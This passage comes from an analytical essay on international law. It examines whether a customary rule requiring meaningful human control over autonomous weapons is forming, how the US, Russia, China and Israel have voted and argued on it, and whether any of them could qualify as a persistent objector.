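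*Customary Law in the Postmodern World Disorder* (2018) argues that a majority of states does not normally simply legislate against a minority, because less active states have often acquiesced in some way. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state's failure to react can be evidence of acceptance if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. This may apply to the many governments that have said little about autonomous weapons, but not to a power that openly objects.

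### Calls for a treaty

Many supporters of human control want a treaty, so their opponents can argue that a new rule would be unnecessary if one already existed. The ICRC has urged states to adopt new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty whose central obligation would be to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". A guide for diplomats from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, sorts governments by whether they support starting negotiations. A government can support negotiations while believing that current law permits the weapons, so the number of governments that do is weak evidence of a customary rule.

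A treaty can also write down law that already exists, or make it more precise. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty followed a UN declaration of principles and repeated some of its language. The American restatement suggested that the declaration might have become law even without the treaty, because every state had approved it, including the main space powers. A human control rule may not have such universal approval. The ICRC thinks humanitarian law already limits autonomous weapons, and sees no contradiction in also asking for new rules.

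The most promising version of this reply relies on undisputed rules. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states seem to agree that existing law allows people to use autonomous functions when distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. States also widely agreed that this use has limits. Participants in SIPRI's workshops gave several reasons, including that some rules are addressed to humans and that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

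If those existing duties require some human control, supporters do not have to show that a new custom has formed, and the argument about specially affected states becomes largely irrelevant. The four powers would be bound by the duties they already accept. But such a rule would probably be narrower than the one campaigners want, and its content would remain open to argument. Jensen would dispute even a narrow version.

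### The Martens Clause

Because there is little state practice to point to, some supporters rely on the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference and now appears in Additional Protocol I and other treaties. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRC used the last two phrases in its report on its 2016 expert meeting when it called for limits on autonomy in weapons. The boldest version of the argument holds that letting a machine decide to kill offends humanity and public conscience, and is therefore unlawful whatever states have done so far.

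I doubt many governments would accept that.

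## What the four powers have said and done, and whether they could exempt themselves

The United States, Russia, China and Israel have all accepted that people must have some role in the use of autonomous weapons. In 2019 they and the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not law, and a commander can be responsible for launching a weapon without having any control over what it hits. But adopting the principles makes it hard for any of the four to argue that it has always rejected a human role. They can still dispute how much control people must have and whether the law requires it.

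### What each power means by human control

The American position rests on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. American diplomats have preferred this wording to "meaningful human control". In an early statement titled *LAWS and Human Rights/Ethics*, the US delegation insisted on separating ethical considerations from legal requirements. The United States has also promoted Draft Articles based on existing humanitarian law, and in 2025 it welcomed Czechia as the eleventh state to endorse them. American forces may well keep a good deal of human judgment in practice, but if they do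 so as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation, their practice adds little opinio juris.

Russia told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that human control was important but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It wanted a human operator or a higher-level control system, which could presumably be another machine, to be able to change how a weapon operates or switch it off.

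Israel also prefers the word "judgment". It has argued that people apply their judgment throughout a weapon's life, from research and testing to the decision to deploy it. On that view, the decisions of engineers and commanders before an attack might be enough, even if nobody supervises the attack.

China has come closest to endorsing a rule. Its 2022 working paper distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time, from unacceptable ones. It listed several features of unacceptable weapons, including a lack of human control throughout a task, an inability to be stopped, and indiscriminate killing. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost no weapons, because few armed forces want a weapon they cannot switch off.

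China has still said much that would embarrass it if it later claimed to have opposed regulation. At the Convention's previous review conference, its ambassador Li Song urged "great powers" in particular to show restraint in developing AI weapons, as the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but did not specify those conditions.

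### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. The committee passed the first draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia voted against, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. The United Nations record of the meeting shows that Russia also announced votes against four individual paragraphs.

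Support in the full Assembly rose from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2024, three states voted against, including Russia, and fifteen abstained, including China and Israel. The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States changed its vote that year and joined Russia in opposing it.

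The United States also changed its vote on a separate resolution about military uses of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a similar text in 2024 but voted no in 2025, as did Israel and Russia. The American delegation complained that the resolution risked leading to global governance of the technology. A government can object to international regulation on that ground and still keep people in control of its own weapons.

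The committee approved a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026, with 163 votes in favour according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support has therefore stayed roughly the same, but the total does not show whether any of the four powers changed position.

These votes are weaker evidence about custom than the totals suggest. The resolutions deal largely with procedure. In 2025 the committee called on the parties to the Convention to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN General Assembly also affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. A state could vote for the resolutions without believing that a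 rule of human control exists. It could also vote against them because it disliked the reference to human rights law or, like Russia, wanted to keep the subject in Geneva.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention had a draft to work from. Their expert group had spent three years under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). At the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force and urged states not to weaken it. The group adopted its report on 4 September. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, it had agreed on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

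The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November to decide what to do next. Most of the 128 parties wanted to negotiate binding rules. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots put the number of opponents worldwide at only about a dozen, naming the same three powers but not China.

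Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The most detailed account of the bargaining that followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a post on the blog of Lex International, a group that advocates new law. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the disputed parts were all in square brackets, the usual sign that states have not agreed on the wording. Under one suggested replacement, the instrument would have mainly "clarified" or "codified" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

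Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step. They replaced the proposed "protocol" with an "instrument" that would have both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone within ninety minutes. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week but attributes the last objections to Russia.

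The final mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which goes slightly further than the old mandate to work on elements of one. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, notes that the parties left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. In the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief calls the result a "significant achievement", while activists call the mandate watered down. The parties still decide by consensus, so any of the four powers can block an instrument.

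A state can refuse to negotiate a treaty without rejecting human control. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That would explain Russia's behaviour even if it had no view on customary law. The argument that existing law is sufficient is also ambiguous. It could mean that the law leaves states free to dispense with human control, or that it already requires enough of it. Only the first meaning is an objection to the human control rule.

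### How the persistent objector rule works

If a human control rule becomes custom despite this opposition because enough states accept it, a dissenting power would have to rely on the persistent objector rule to exempt itself. The idea goes back to two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In the *Asylum* case (1950), Colombia had sheltered Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician accused of rebellion, in its embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom entitled it to decide on its own that his alleged offence was political, which would have obliged Peru to let him leave the country safely. The Court found no such custom. It added that even if the custom had existed, Colombia could not have relied on it against Peru, because Peru had repudiated it by not ratifying the relevant treaties.

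In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain challenged the way Norway measured its coastal waters and relied on a rule limiting lines across the mouth of a bay to ten miles. The Court held that this was not a general rule of international law. It also remarked that the limit would not have applied to Norway in any event, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

The Court did not exempt a state from an established rule in either case. It had already decided that there was no rule, so its remarks about Peru and Norway, which lawyers have relied on heavily, were not needed to decide the cases. *Asylum* also concerned a regional custom, and Peru had done little more than stay out of some treaties.

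The International Law Commission set out the modern version of the persistent objector rule in Conclusion 15. The state must object while the customary rule is forming, express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. It can object in words alone, without building or using a weapon. It must repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up, though not on every occasion, and must avoid significant contradictions. An objection made after the rule has formed does not exempt the state. In a dispute, the objecting state has to prove its record of objection.

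The Commission distinguishes between exempting a state from a rule and blocking the rule, as both sides did in the dispute over Rule 45 on environmental damage. If the United States proved its exemption from a human control rule, Britain and Brazil would still have to follow the rule, and Russia would have to prove its own record of objection separately. Blocking a rule requires objections from a "significant number" of states. The Commission did not say how many that is, so a dozen opponents could not be sure in advance whether they would block the rule or only exempt themselves.

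The rule may not have worked often. The Commission calls it widely accepted, citing the US Defense Department's law of war manual among other sources. In the Commission's own example, several states objected when others began to claim territorial seas of up to twelve miles, but they gave up as part of a wider settlement on the law of the sea. The American scholar Jonathan Charney argued in 1985 that objectors seldom hold out once a rule is well established, because the pressure to conform is too strong. South Africa's resistance did not exempt it from the ban on apartheid.

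The four powers may be better able than most states to resist pressure, because they have large armed forces and three of them can veto Security Council action. A legal exemption might therefore matter less to them at home than in a foreign court or in a joint operation with allies who accept the rule.

### Whether the four would qualify

None of the four appears to have claimed this status for autonomous weapons. The table applies the Commission's requirements to what these states have said so far, and the judgments in it are inferences.

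| Power | Objected in time? | Clearly expressed? | Known to other states? | Maintained without contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if denying a legal duty counts | Doubtful, since its own policy requires human judgment | Yes | Mostly, though its votes changed in 2025 |
| Russia | Yes, if opposing new binding rules counts | Doubtful, since it also calls human control important | Yes | Yes on binding rules, no on human control itself |
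| China | No clear objection | No | No objection to make known | No |
| Israel | Yes, if saying existing law is enough counts | Doubtful, since it accepts a role for human judgment | Yes | Weakly, since it abstained in 2023 and 2024 |

The United States probably has the best case for exemption. Its diplomats separated law from ethics early on, and its domestic policy does not contradict them, because a government can require something of its own forces while denying that international law requires it. Its votes for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions weaken this case only a little, since neither resolution declared a rule of human control. But an opponent would cite those votes and ask why a state that objected to the rule supported two resolutions from a campaign to regulate these weapons.

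Russia has the most consistent voting record, but it has mainly opposed new law and new forums. Its 2024 submission is hard to reconcile with rejecting human control outright. Russia could more plausibly object to any rule that prescribes a particular form of control, such as a person approving each target. The American and Israeli preference for "judgment" would support a similar objection. All three might then accept a loose version of the rule and claim exemption only from a strict one.

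Israel's abstentions weaken its claim to an exemption because an abstention does not show whether a state opposes the rule, the forum or the timing. They would not defeat the claim if Israel had clearly objected elsewhere. Its argument in Geneva that existing law is sufficient comes closest to a clear objection, but it is ambiguous in the way already described.

China could hardly exempt itself on its present record. It has abstained, supported an eventual treaty and defined acceptable weapons as those under human control. It could object to a stricter rule than the one in its working paper, but it would have to start objecting before that rule formed.

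A state can object to a rule that it says does not exist because, as the International Law Commission notes, an objector may want to stop the rule from forming, to escape it if it forms anyway, or both. The states that resisted the twelve-mile limit may have wanted both. A government can therefore deny that there is a human control rule and add that it would not consider itself bound by one. The added statement matters because an objector must leave no doubt that it rejects the emerging rule or does not intend to follow it. Saying that "existing law is sufficient" probably does not meet that requirement.

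The four still have time to make such a statement, since it would be hard to argue that a specific human control rule had already become custom by late 2026. But no one announces when a practice becomes law, so a power that waits for a court or a large majority of states to declare the rule may be too late.

Even a state with a perfect record of objection might be bound if human control became a peremptory norm. Conclusion 15 leaves that question open, but in *Domingues* (2002) the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that the ban on executing people for crimes they committed before the age of eighteen had become peremptory, and so bound the United States despite its objections. Supporters of human control are a long way from showing anything similar. They would need the international community of states as a whole to accept that no state may depart from the rule, and states have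 not yet agreed even to negotiate it.
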